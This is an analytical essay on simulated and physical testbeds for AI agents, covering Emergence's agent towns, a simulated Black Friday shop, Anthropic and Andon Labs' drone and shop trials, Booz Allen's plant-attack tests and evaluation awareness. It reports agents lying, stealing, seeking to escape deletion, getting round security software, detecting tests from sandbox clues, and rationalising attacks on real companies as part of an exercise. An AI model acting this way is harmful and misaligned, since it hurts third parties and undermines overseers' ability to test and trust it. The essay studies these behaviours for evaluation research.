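In September 2026, Emergence released results from Emergence World 2, which had seven towns and ran for 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that this time the researchers staged unexpected events, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. When agents believed that humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

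Staging shocks in a simulated compound is a useful idea because the designer chooses the moment and can compare behaviour before and after. For example, once the receptionist has known the courier for two weeks, a stranger could ring up and claim that the company has dismissed the courier. But agents in a long run change anyway, so the comparison also needs a town without the shock, which Barkley doesn't mention.

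In the second experiment, the agents running on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote wordier messages full of jargon, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. Satya Nitta, Emergence's chief executive, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent.

The short messages may have a more mundane explanation. The instructions in the first experiment warned agents that they would lose energy and influence through empty talk. If Emergence kept that rule, agents had a good reason to be brief. That rule wouldn't explain the Gemini agents' messages, but strange language alone isn't evidence of concealment. Better evidence would be agents writing less clearly when they thought humans were reading than when they thought nobody was.

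In the second experiment, the all-Grok town again ended on the fourth day, which is one hint that results can repeat. This time it ended because the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy.

### Seventy-two mornings in a shop

Rule-breaking can appear within hours. World Wide Technology's simulated Black Friday mornings lasted two hours each and produced theft, fraud and broken promises. The firm gave its twelve shoppers fixed budgets, competing wish lists and personal reasons to buy, such as a child's birthday or a broken oven. The manager could throw people out, and the reseller traded for profit in the car park. In the permissive version, agents could also hide stock, block an aisle or invent new actions. The firm recorded the agents' actions, read their conversations and interviewed every agent afterwards.

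Because the agents could invent their own actions, they showed behaviour that a fixed menu would have hidden. One manager threw out a shopper who had stolen a television. The thief then offered the victim $700 for it, although the victim had paid only $400. The victim refused and asked for a theft report. The manager called the police, although nothing in its instructions had suggested doing so. Managers running on one lab's model tried to call the police on five of the six mornings when they saw a theft. Managers running on other labs' models saw thefts on ten mornings and never tried. An employer might want to know this before putting an agent in charge of a reception desk.

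Short runs also let the firm vary the agents' instructions, which Emergence kept the same in all its towns. Thefts became more common as the shoppers' instructions became more permissive, but two labs' models never stole in any condition. These counts support Dumey's explanation that conduct is the product of the model's training, the permissions it has and the instructions it receives.

A two-hour test may, however, overstate how often an agent would cheat people it has to work with. One reseller, whose instructions said that promises were optional, bought two pairs of headphones honestly, then spent the last four minutes collecting $705 and an air fryer from six shoppers and delivered nothing. The shopper that broke its promises not to steal also waited until the last minute. Agents have little to lose by cheating if they know the shop is about to close and nobody will meet again, whereas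 in a town they would have to face their victims the next day. I think this is a stronger argument for long simulations than most of what happened in Emergence's towns.

### The companies' conclusions and outside opinion

Both companies have a commercial interest in these questions. Emergence builds agents for businesses and the software that coordinates them. Nitta told Verdict that "no amount of model-level guardrails" would keep such systems predictable, and he proposes adding formal verification, a mathematical proof that the surrounding software cannot carry out a forbidden action. Because World Wide Technology works with frontier labs, Dumey doesn't name the lab whose models stole, so outsiders can't check whether that lab's model also behaved badly in Emergence's towns.

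Nitta's proposal is sensible for actions that software controls. If the program had prevented agents from burning buildings, there would have been no fires. But the need for such a safeguard doesn't depend on 15-day simulations, and the results don't show that training always fails, because the agents in the Claude town committed no listed crimes. Formal verification would also do little to stop lies, which the agents told in ordinary messages. Blocking the lies would require software that could tell a false plea from a true one.

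Outside researchers who spoke to Live Science saw value in long tests but were wary of the conclusions. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University agreed that short tests reveal too little about drift and instability, but warned that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. She regards Emergence World as a way to explore what could happen rather than a forecast, and would use both short and long tests. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, was more worried about reading too much into single runs. He thinks long tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they find.

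### A courier with a history

Memory is the most useful feature to borrow from these towns for the courier's building. The receptionist could keep a record of how much she trusts each visitor, and the guard could check badges less carefully as faces become familiar. The designer could then measure whether a courier who has been friendly for three weeks gets through the corridor door more often than a new one. This would test the site as well as the agent, since a detection probability of 0.7 on the first day might be much lower by the fifteenth.

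The towns help much less with the guarding itself. Emergence's police station accepts complaints, but none of the ten residents is a police officer. Thieves can't hide, because the victim and everyone nearby automatically learn who did it, and the program then sends the thief home. Agents can reach a building with a single command, without passing a lock or a patrol. World Wide Technology's shop is somewhat closer to a guarded site because its manager can eject people, but customers are still meant to come in.

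Long runs are also expensive. Emergence World 2 used more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens, or about 7 billion per town. At that level of use, few designers could afford to simulate three weeks of office life hundreds of times to measure how often an agent such as the courier misbehaves.

The designer could use less computation by running the three weeks once, saving the world state and every agent's memories just before the courier reaches the open door, and repeating only the last hour. The designer could restart from that point a hundred times, with the door open or locked, or with the receptionist's memories of the courier erased. But all of those runs would share one history. If the receptionist took a dislike to the courier in the first week, she would dislike him in every run where she still remembered him, so the designer would still need to simulate several offices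 from the beginning.

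## The case for checking simulations against physical trials

Simulating several offices from the start would show how much the outcome depends on a particular office's history, but not whether a real receptionist behaves like any of the simulated ones. Some researchers therefore argue that people should trust a simulation only where someone has compared its predictions with the results of the same task done with real equipment, people and premises.

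Supporters of physical trials argue that a simulation repeats its designer's mistakes. A designer who doesn't know that guards wave regular couriers through will leave this out of the guard's rules, and probably out of any checks on those rules. Running the simulation ten thousand times makes the results more precise but doesn't correct the omission. Extra judge models help only if they don't share the designer's mistake. Such errors tend to emerge when someone checks the simulation against evidence the designer didn't use. The simulated city of Higashihiroshima matched the census data used to build it, but mobile-phone records showed that its typical commute was twice as long as the real one.

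Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, gives a similar reason in its *Safety Report* (2025) for letting agents run real vending machines. It believes that safe AI requires real-world data.

Physical trials can also show what kind of sim-to-real gap a testbed has. Suppose two agents succeed in 80% and 60% of runs in simulation, but in 50% and 30% of attempts in a real office. The simulated success rates are 30 points too high, but the ranking is correct. If the second agent instead succeeds in 55% of office attempts, the ranking is wrong. Researchers need physical trials of at least two agents to tell these cases apart.

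### A drone in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs made one of the most direct comparisons in Project Pilot (2026). The task was to make a small commercial drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic points out that search-and-rescue teams could use this ability, but so could people who have no right to follow someone. The model writes the code that steers the drone.

Andon Labs split the job into five parts and reproduced each in software, and these simulations became the benchmark Drone-Bench. The last column gives the best result any model achieved in the tests Anthropic reported.

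| Part | What the model's code has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn video of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles | About 47% of the baseline |
| Localise | Work out from the camera view where the drone is on the map | Passed the baseline |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it | Passed the baseline |
| Detect | Find the person in the drone's video, given a photo | Passed the baseline |
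| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance | Passed the baseline |

The Andon Labs team, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, set the baseline. They worked with coding agents to write a program for each part of the task, then combined the programs and completed the whole task on a real drone. A model passes a part if it does at least as well as the team's program. The scores are easier to interpret than most because the programs that define a pass have worked together in a real office. People and AI could beat this baseline with more effort, and the baseline doesn't show what people could do without AI.

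Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every part. Anthropic advised on the benchmark but had no access to it, so it could not tune its models to the test items.

The best model, Fable 5, passed the baseline on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average result passed on only three. According to Anthropic, the average run trails the best run by about six months, so a model's best run is a rough forecast of what its successors will do regularly.

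Fable 5's code then flew the real drone. It detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline, but it couldn't get from one room to another. It once flew the drone into a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway. Anthropic attributes the failure to reconstruction errors that compounded during localisation and navigation.

The software tests had predicted much of this, showing that Fable 5 was good at detecting and following but bad at making maps. They didn't reveal how much a bad map would hurt performance, because Fable 5 had passed the navigation part. The benchmark presumably tests navigation with an accurate map, whereas on the real drone the code had to use the map it had made.

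Anthropic describes real flights by Fable 5 and the baseline, but none by the other 14 models. The trial therefore supports the benchmark's findings about Fable 5's strengths and weaknesses, but it's much weaker evidence that the benchmark ranks all 15 models correctly.

*Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass the whole benchmark in September 2026. It did better than the human team with its coding agents on all five parts. Those who insist on physical trials would treat this result as a prediction that Astra could complete the task on a real drone, to be checked by a flight like Fable 5's.

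### What splitting a task reveals, and what it can miss

If Andon Labs had scored only the complete task, Fable 5 would have failed, as presumably would every model before it, and the scores would have shown no progress until a model succeeded. The five separate scores showed steady improvement and identified reconstructing the office as the part still missing. Anthropic wrote that the whole task would be within reach once a model could do that part, and Astra did so soon afterwards.

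Separate scores for each part of a task can also overstate a model's ability, particularly when they come from its best run, as the best-of-three rates in VirtualCrime did. A model that succeeds at each of five parts only 20% of the time will usually complete any one of them at least once in ten runs, but it will almost never complete all five in a row. Fable 5 was much more reliable than this, but its average score is still a better measure than its best run of whether it could do the whole job.

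Multiplying the average success rates of the parts can mislead too, because the parts of a real task affect one another. For example, a drone 50 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side when it flies through the middle of a 90-centimetre doorway. Suppose the map puts the doorway 9 centimetres too far to the left, the drone's estimate of its own position is off by 8, and a gust from the air conditioning adds another 6. Each error alone would be harmless, but if they all point the same way, they add up to 23 centimetres and the drone hits the frame. The parts can also compensate for one another. A drone that keeps checking its position can correct for imprecise controls, and then it succeeds more often than the multiplied rates would suggest.

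Anthropic infers that a model which passes all five parts could do the whole surveillance task at least as well as the Andon Labs team. That inference is reasonable as long as each score captures everything the next part needs. A map might match the baseline's overall accuracy but wrongly show the only doorway on the route as blocked. A designer could test for such problems without a drone by running the five parts in sequence in software, giving each part the model's own output from the previous one. If the sequence worked in software but failed in the office, the simulation would be at fault, whereas failure in both would mean that the parts did not fit together.

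A list of parts may also omit something the job requires. Drone-Bench, for example, has no separate part for deciding that the task is over. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) suggests that models can be weak at this. In its drone tests, called *DroneCATS*, models control a drone directly. Small open models navigate well but fail to keep to the required format and to end the task properly. A courier agent with the same fault might find the laboratory but never hand over the part it is carrying.

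A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where Andon Labs announced the benchmark, thought the five parts made the task "overstructured", because a person asked to find somebody in a building would start walking, avoid obstacles and build up a mental map along the way. Andon Labs replied that it had considered letting models choose each movement, such as going forward three metres, but that this was too slow to follow anyone and the models were very bad at it. This is plausible, since newer models had difficulty with long walks through the simulated Hong Kong. But a benchmark divided in this way measures how well a model carries out one particular method, so a model that found its own way of doing the job could be better than its scores suggest.

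Since the benchmark covers one office, a model's trouble with reconstruction might have been specific to that floor. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page describes another Andon Labs test that could help settle this. Agents look at about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and draw floor plans that must show the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. If models also did badly there, the weakness would be more general.

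### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, a simulated business in which a model runs a vending machine and has to stay coherent over a long period. Anthropic describes a real shop as the logical next step. In 2025, the two companies put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, and people restocked the shelves.

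Vending-Bench was designed to find failures in which an agent loses track of things over a long run, and Claudius had many of these in the real shop. After a customer questioned the discounts, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then went back to offering them within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed to be a person for a night and a morning, and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

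The customers caused other failures. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a craze for metal cubes, and Claudius sold them at a loss. Others talked it into discounts and free goods. Andon Labs later installed seven machines in the offices of several AI and technology companies, with more than 500 users. People tried to trick the agents several times a day at every site. One customer persuaded an agent to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, although Andon Labs intervened regularly.

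These results are out of date because the models were much weaker than today's. The latest phase Anthropic seems to have published is from December 2025. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that had moved on to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, with branches in New York and London. The agent could see what it had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

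Another copy of the same model acted as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive.

The improved shop still failed in ways that would have been hard to script in advance. The table lists some failures from both phases and what a simulated shop would need to reproduce them.

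| Failure in the real shop | What a simulation would need |
|---|---|
| Claudius brought back discounts days after abolishing them | A run of several days and an agent that has to rely on its notes |
| It sold metal cubes below cost | Customers who want unusual goods, and prices the agent has to look up |
| It was ready to fix a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, which a US law of 1958 forbids | A customer who proposes something the designer never listed, and a judge who knows the law |
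| It believed an employee who claimed that a whole department had voted for a name | Customers who lie about other customers |
| It offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, which is below California's minimum wage | Freedom to make promises for which the agent has no tool |

A designer could add any of these to a simulation once somebody had seen it happen, but thinking of the onion contract beforehand is much harder. This is the best argument for running a real shop, and Anthropic likewise remarks that simulations "only get you so far". The same presumably applies to a company site, where real visitors and staff will say things to a receptionist that no designer would have written.

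It is much harder to explain an agent's improvement in a real shop than in a simulation. Between the two phases, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the management. The customers' behavior changed too, because employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals and moved on to other tricks. Anthropic thinks that making the agent follow procedures was among the most effective changes. This may well be right, but the shop trial can't isolate the effect of that change, as a simulation could.

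The shop was also partly simulated. In the first phase, Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. Most of the customers worked for the company that had made the model and enjoyed trying to break it, so they weren't typical office workers. Andon Labs accepts that so many attempts to trick its agents may reduce realism, but considers this worthwhile because it exposes more faults. Physical trials vary in how realistic they are, so a designer who uses one to check a simulation should ask how closely it resembles the place where the agent will eventually work.

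### A robot dog and a beach ball

A physical trial can show in a single day how much an AI model helps people work with a robot. In August 2025, two teams of four Anthropic employees, none of them experts in robotics, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), that team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

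Two of the day's mishaps came from features of the room. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. The team had also trained its program to recognise a green ball, which worked until somebody put the ball on green artificial grass. A simulation would have revealed both mistakes only if its designer had included the table and made the floor green.

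Claude Opus 4.7 repeated most of the tasks in 2026 with hardly any human help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that it took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds to finish the four tasks both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other. But it still couldn't bring back the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and push, but it controlled the ball poorly.

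The human teams hadn't managed to program this either, though after some practice people could do it by hand, by seeing where the ball had gone, working out what they had done wrong and adjusting the next push. Opus 4.7 would have looked completely successful if it had been scored only on connecting to the robot, reading its sensors and spotting the ball. The drone trial had a similar result, with good scores on several parts hiding a failure of the whole.

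### Real machines in an isolated laboratory

Testing on real equipment in a laboratory is a middle course between simulating everything and experimenting on a working site. In a test reported in October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen used its laboratory in Virginia, which stands in for a manufacturing plant. The laboratory has hundreds of real devices, including industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It is isolated, so nothing the AI models did could affect a working factory.

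Frontier models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set them for attacking this plant, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. ("OT" is operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.) In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. The models needed a person's approval before taking any action with a physical effect. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the systems that control the equipment.

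Real equipment can behave in ways that a simulation might leave out. One controller at first rejected an instruction, and a local setting on a machine blocked a different instruction. Security software slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often worked around it. A simulation would have overestimated the models' abilities if it had omitted such obstacles, and underestimated them if it had treated every rejection as final.

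Requiring human approval made the test safer but limited what it could measure. The test shows that the models could move the arm, but not whether a model would have refrained from moving it if nobody had been there to approve. Achieving each objective also doesn't show that the models could do so reliably.

Help Net Security concludes that 16 minutes leaves almost no time for a human defender to step in. Whether that is enough time depends on how soon somebody notices the attack and how quickly they respond. A fuller test would include a defending team on duty and time its response. Booz Allen sells security services for industrial systems, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

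The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has taken a similar approach. *An Improved Robotic Workcell for Operational Technology (OT) Research* (Zimmerman, Pease and Dawson, 2025) describes a small manufacturing cell there that imitates a real production system as closely as possible without reproducing a whole production line. Researchers use the cell to study subjects such as cybersecurity and digital twins.

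Mixing real and simulated parts can also help to locate a simulation's errors. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* page describes a platform that imitates hardware in software and can connect real devices to simulated ones. A designer could use such a platform to test an agent on a fully simulated site, then replace the simulated badge reader with a real one and repeat the test. If the agent's results changed, the likely cause would be an error in the model of the badge reader. The designer could then do the same with a camera or a lock. A real receptionist would be harder to include, but a volunteer could play the role by answering the courier's messages.

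### Objections to relying on physical trials

Physical trials are usually few, which limits what they can confirm. Ilie and colleagues ran three trials of Opus 4.7 and found its times fairly consistent, but an agent that succeeds only 37% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Suppose a simulation predicts that an intruder will succeed in 15% of attempts, and the designer can run only 20 real ones. The expected number of successes is three, but any number from zero to six would be compatible with the prediction. Twenty attempts can reveal that a simulation is badly wrong, but they can't confirm that it is accurate to within a few percentage points.

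Physical trials are also slow. Setting up the drone takes so much longer than a simulated run that Andon Labs reproduced the tasks in software. Developers may replace a model before a months-long trial ends, as happened twice in Project Vend. Requiring a physical check before anyone trusts a simulation could therefore leave companies with well-validated results about models they no longer use. It is more practical to validate the testbed rather than each model, and to repeat the physical check when a new model does something its predecessors couldn't.

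Even a successful comparison shows only that a simulation matches the site where the trial took place. Project Pilot used one office floor and a limited number of people, the drone flew slowly, and nobody tested it outdoors in a crowd. Anthropic says that assessing operational use would take more varied and realistic experiments. A simulation that matches that office may fail to match a warehouse with bad lighting. Researchers would have to compare it with several different sites before they could have much confidence in its predictions for a new one.

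A simulation that nobody has checked can still be useful. While Fable 5 was working on the code for following a person, it built a crude overhead simulation based on its guess at what the test environment looked like. The guess was inaccurate, but the simulation still helped it catch some easy bugs. A rough model of a company site could likewise expose an agent that forgets its instructions or a guard whose rules contradict each other. Physical evidence is much more important when somebody wants to use a simulation to predict how often a real site would stop an intruder.

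Some trials are too dangerous to run, such as letting an experimental agent attack a working chemical plant or provoke an armed guard. These are also the events for which people most need simulation, so a strict demand for a physical comparison would rule it out where it is most useful. The designer can still safely check many of the simulation's inputs, such as how long a locked door delays somebody, how often a camera misses a visitor in poor light, and how quickly guards respond to a drill. A paired trial, in which the same harmless task takes place on the real and the simulated site, could test how some of these work together, but the outcome of a fight with an armed guard would still have to be calculated.

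## Whether the agent takes the simulated world for real

A paired trial on a real and a simulated site can mislead if the agent can tell which is which. Suppose the courier goes through the open door in 30% of simulated runs but only 5% of real ones. The designer might look for a fault in the simulated guard, when the difference arose because the courier worked out which building was simulated and decided that nothing behind its door mattered. An agent's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Nobody knows whether models have beliefs as people do, so "the agent believes" is shorthand for what it writes and how it acts.

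An agent that recognises a test may score higher or lower as a result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a capability test, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of tests to cheat. An agent can also mistake a real building for a test, which may harm people as well as distort a score.

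The three views of what simulated compounds are good for differ on how much it matters whether the agent believes the site is real. It matters less to someone who casts the model as the intruder, because they assign the role openly and mainly need the agent to try hard. Someone who watches a simulated town to learn what agents are inclined to do needs them to act as they would among real neighbours. Physical trials put the agent in a real place, but the agent may still not believe it is real.

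### Measuring what the agent suspects

The easiest way to check whether an agent takes the simulated world for real is to read its reasoning. Many models write out their thoughts before acting, and another model can search that text for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

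Several measurements from 2026 are lower, but they vary with the scenario. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), an ordinary model raised the possibility of a test in one of 144 episodes of one scenario. On a separate benchmark, the rate for this model and a comparison model was between 6% and 23%. A rate from one testbed is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and these studies differ too much to show a trend.

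This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Evaluators may also have no access to the reasoning, or see only a summary, as happened with many of the models in *Propensity Inference* (2026).

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal signals of six open models for unspoken awareness of being tested. They recorded how these signals differed between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, then checked whether the same difference separated real users' messages from benchmark questions. It did so better than chance in all six models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. Prompts with the most test-like internal signals were hardly more likely to produce an answer that mentioned a test. The signal may partly reflect the different style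 of benchmark questions, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested. Still, a courier agent may have recognised a test even if it never mentions one.

The designer can instead ask the model directly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether a subtle mistake would have harmed anybody in the real world. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors.

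In a side experiment, six of the models also mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time. The average score was 0.41 when the assistant in the session was Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 when it was a GPT model and 0.60 when it was a Gemini model. These mistakes are at least as worrying for a simulated company site as the models' skill at spotting real tests.

Part of this suspicion may come from the question, because asking whether something is a test suggests that it might be. The AUROC doesn't change if the question raises every score equally, but nobody has shown that it does. The method also relies on honest answers. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. A designer who wants to question the courier should do it after the run, so that the question can't affect his behaviour,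 and should word it neutrally. In VirtualCrime's follow-up questioning, claiming that the events were real changed some models' answers.

To find out whether knowing it is being tested changes an agent's behaviour, the designer has to run the same scene twice with only one difference. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this by adding a sentence to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The measured bias fell sharply. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another group found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

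Both findings could be right. Telling an agent that its behaviour is being tested also hints that it should behave well, and does so much more strongly than a passing suspicion. The matched comparison can also mislead, because the designer can't remove a suspicion the courier already has. If the courier suspects a test even without the announcement, the results of the two versions will look alike, and the designer may wrongly conclude that awareness has no effect.

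Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to change how strongly it suspects a test. In one example from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), weakening the signals linked to test awareness led a model to carry out a harmful task. In another, strengthening them led a model to comply where it had refused. Because the direction of the effect varies, it makes sense to separate recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends.

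### Clues outside the simulated building

A designer might make the lobby, the guards and the receptionist's small talk realistic, but run the agent playing the courier on a computer with "agent-test" in its name, which could reveal that the site is simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this problem in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* Researchers placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it.

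OpenClaw identified the institute by name and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the settings. It used a list of more than a thousand model names to reconstruct a history of the institute's research, and it concluded that it was inside an evaluation. The researchers hid more after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same information. Because it had been told to investigate, this shows what an agent can discover, and an agent doing an ordinary task may never look. Removing everything doesn't solve the problem because, as AISI notes, an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

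Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Is this machine playing?*, a study of what a capable agent does when nobody gives it a task. They put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions and had six commands, such as jump, pick up and throw. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored. Every hour the island and the conversation restarted, and only the agent's own files, including its notes, carried over. In the main experiment, thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on their own copy of the island.

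The agents built towers, laid out patterns, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has the outward marks of play, because the agents made up their own rules, repeated activities with variations, pretended objects were something else, and pursued goals for no further reward. The agents also learned, and when given an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of 13 newcomers.

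The study doesn't measure whether the agents took the island for real, and its designers hardly hid that it was artificial, since each observation included a field called "game_status". In early runs without proper isolation, some agents inferred from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. A more convincing island would not have removed this clue, because the folders were outside the simulation. The researchers then cut off each agent's access to everything except the island and its own files.

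A mistaken belief can also last if an agent writes it down. On the island, one agent noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. This was false, and its towers became taller once the researchers deleted the note. An agent that writes "this office is a simulation" in its notes might likewise carry that assumption into every later office it works in, including a real one.

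### Three tests that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents running on its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

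Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address, and in four runs it attacked the real company. Its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the systems as real in all four, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and the program ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model reasoned that the upload would be a real and unacceptable attack if it were on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it wasn't. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that the environment was simulated. When real security scanners began to install the program, it treated them as part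 of the exercise.

The third model, an internal research model newer than the other two, also broke into a real company's application while assuming that everything it reached was simulated. It later noticed that the machine belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with progress from the oldest model to the newest, but warns that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. Each model had a different task and different evidence. The third model's clue may have been harder to explain away than a date on a clock.

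A fourth case, from a January test with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, came to light in September. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered that its target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers were that the machine had been built for the exercise, and 21% were that the machine was real but still part of the exercise.

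The 21% is important because it helps distinguish two questions that "evaluation awareness" tends to combine: whether an agent believes a site is real, and whether it believes it has permission to break in. An agent may know that a site is real and still think it has permission, and two of the Opus 4.7 runs followed this reasoning. Designers should therefore ask the agent whose site it is and what it may do there, as well as whether the site is real.

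Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, although the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of August the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the Mythos 5 run better, because the model noticed evidence against the false description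 of its situation that testers had given it, and found reasons to dismiss that evidence.

### Would a more realistic world help?

If agents recognise tests by their flaws, designers can try to remove those flaws. The courier's building could have irrelevant emails, staff with routine errands of their own, and a computer with an ordinary name. These changes should make propensity tests more informative, at least until agents learn to spot subtler clues.

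Making simulations more realistic also makes it harder for an agent to recognise a real site. Suppose an agent has met 99 realistic simulated offices for every real one. In a new office, it notices a complaint about the coffee machine, a detail ten times as common in real offices as in simulated ones. The odds that this office is real rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. If designers add coffee complaints to their simulations until they are equally common in both, the detail is no longer evidence either way, and the probability stays at 1%. Anthropic similarly notes that its own tests often include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that an agent has left the simulation.

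However, an agent should stop long before it is convinced that the site is real, because carrying on in a real company's systems usually does much more harm than interrupting an exercise. A human security tester who saw a 9% chance that he had strayed into a stranger's office would presumably stop and ask.

It is better still if the right action doesn't depend on the agent's guess. Anthropic thinks it likely that Claude would never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in and out of scope. A simulated compound can test whether an agent respects such limits. The designer could put a second invented company next door, tell the agent that the exercise covers only the first building, and leave the neighbour's side entrance open. An agent that goes in has broken its instructions whether it thinks the neighbour is real or not. (It may respect the boundary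 only because it suspects a test, so a pass is less informative than a failure.)

More realism therefore partly corrects one error and probably worsens the other. Capability tests don't need the agent to be fooled, so the designer can tell it that the site is simulated and list everything that belongs to the site.

### Is a recognised test still worth running?

Some evidence suggests that designers can worry less about whether models suspect a test. The study of 15 models' reasoning compared how openly models acknowledged hints from users and hints from tools. Removing every transcript that mentioned a test reduced no model's gap between the two by more than 0.002. This reassurance covers only stated suspicion, because the filter could not remove transcripts in which the model suspected a test without saying so.

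The July incidents provide a better argument. For most of each run, the agents acted as they thought appropriate in a simulation, but the damage was real. An agent's behaviour in a world it considers fictional is therefore a fair guide to what it will do when it mistakes a real place for a fictional one. This is useful to know even if the agent would behave well in a place it recognised as real.

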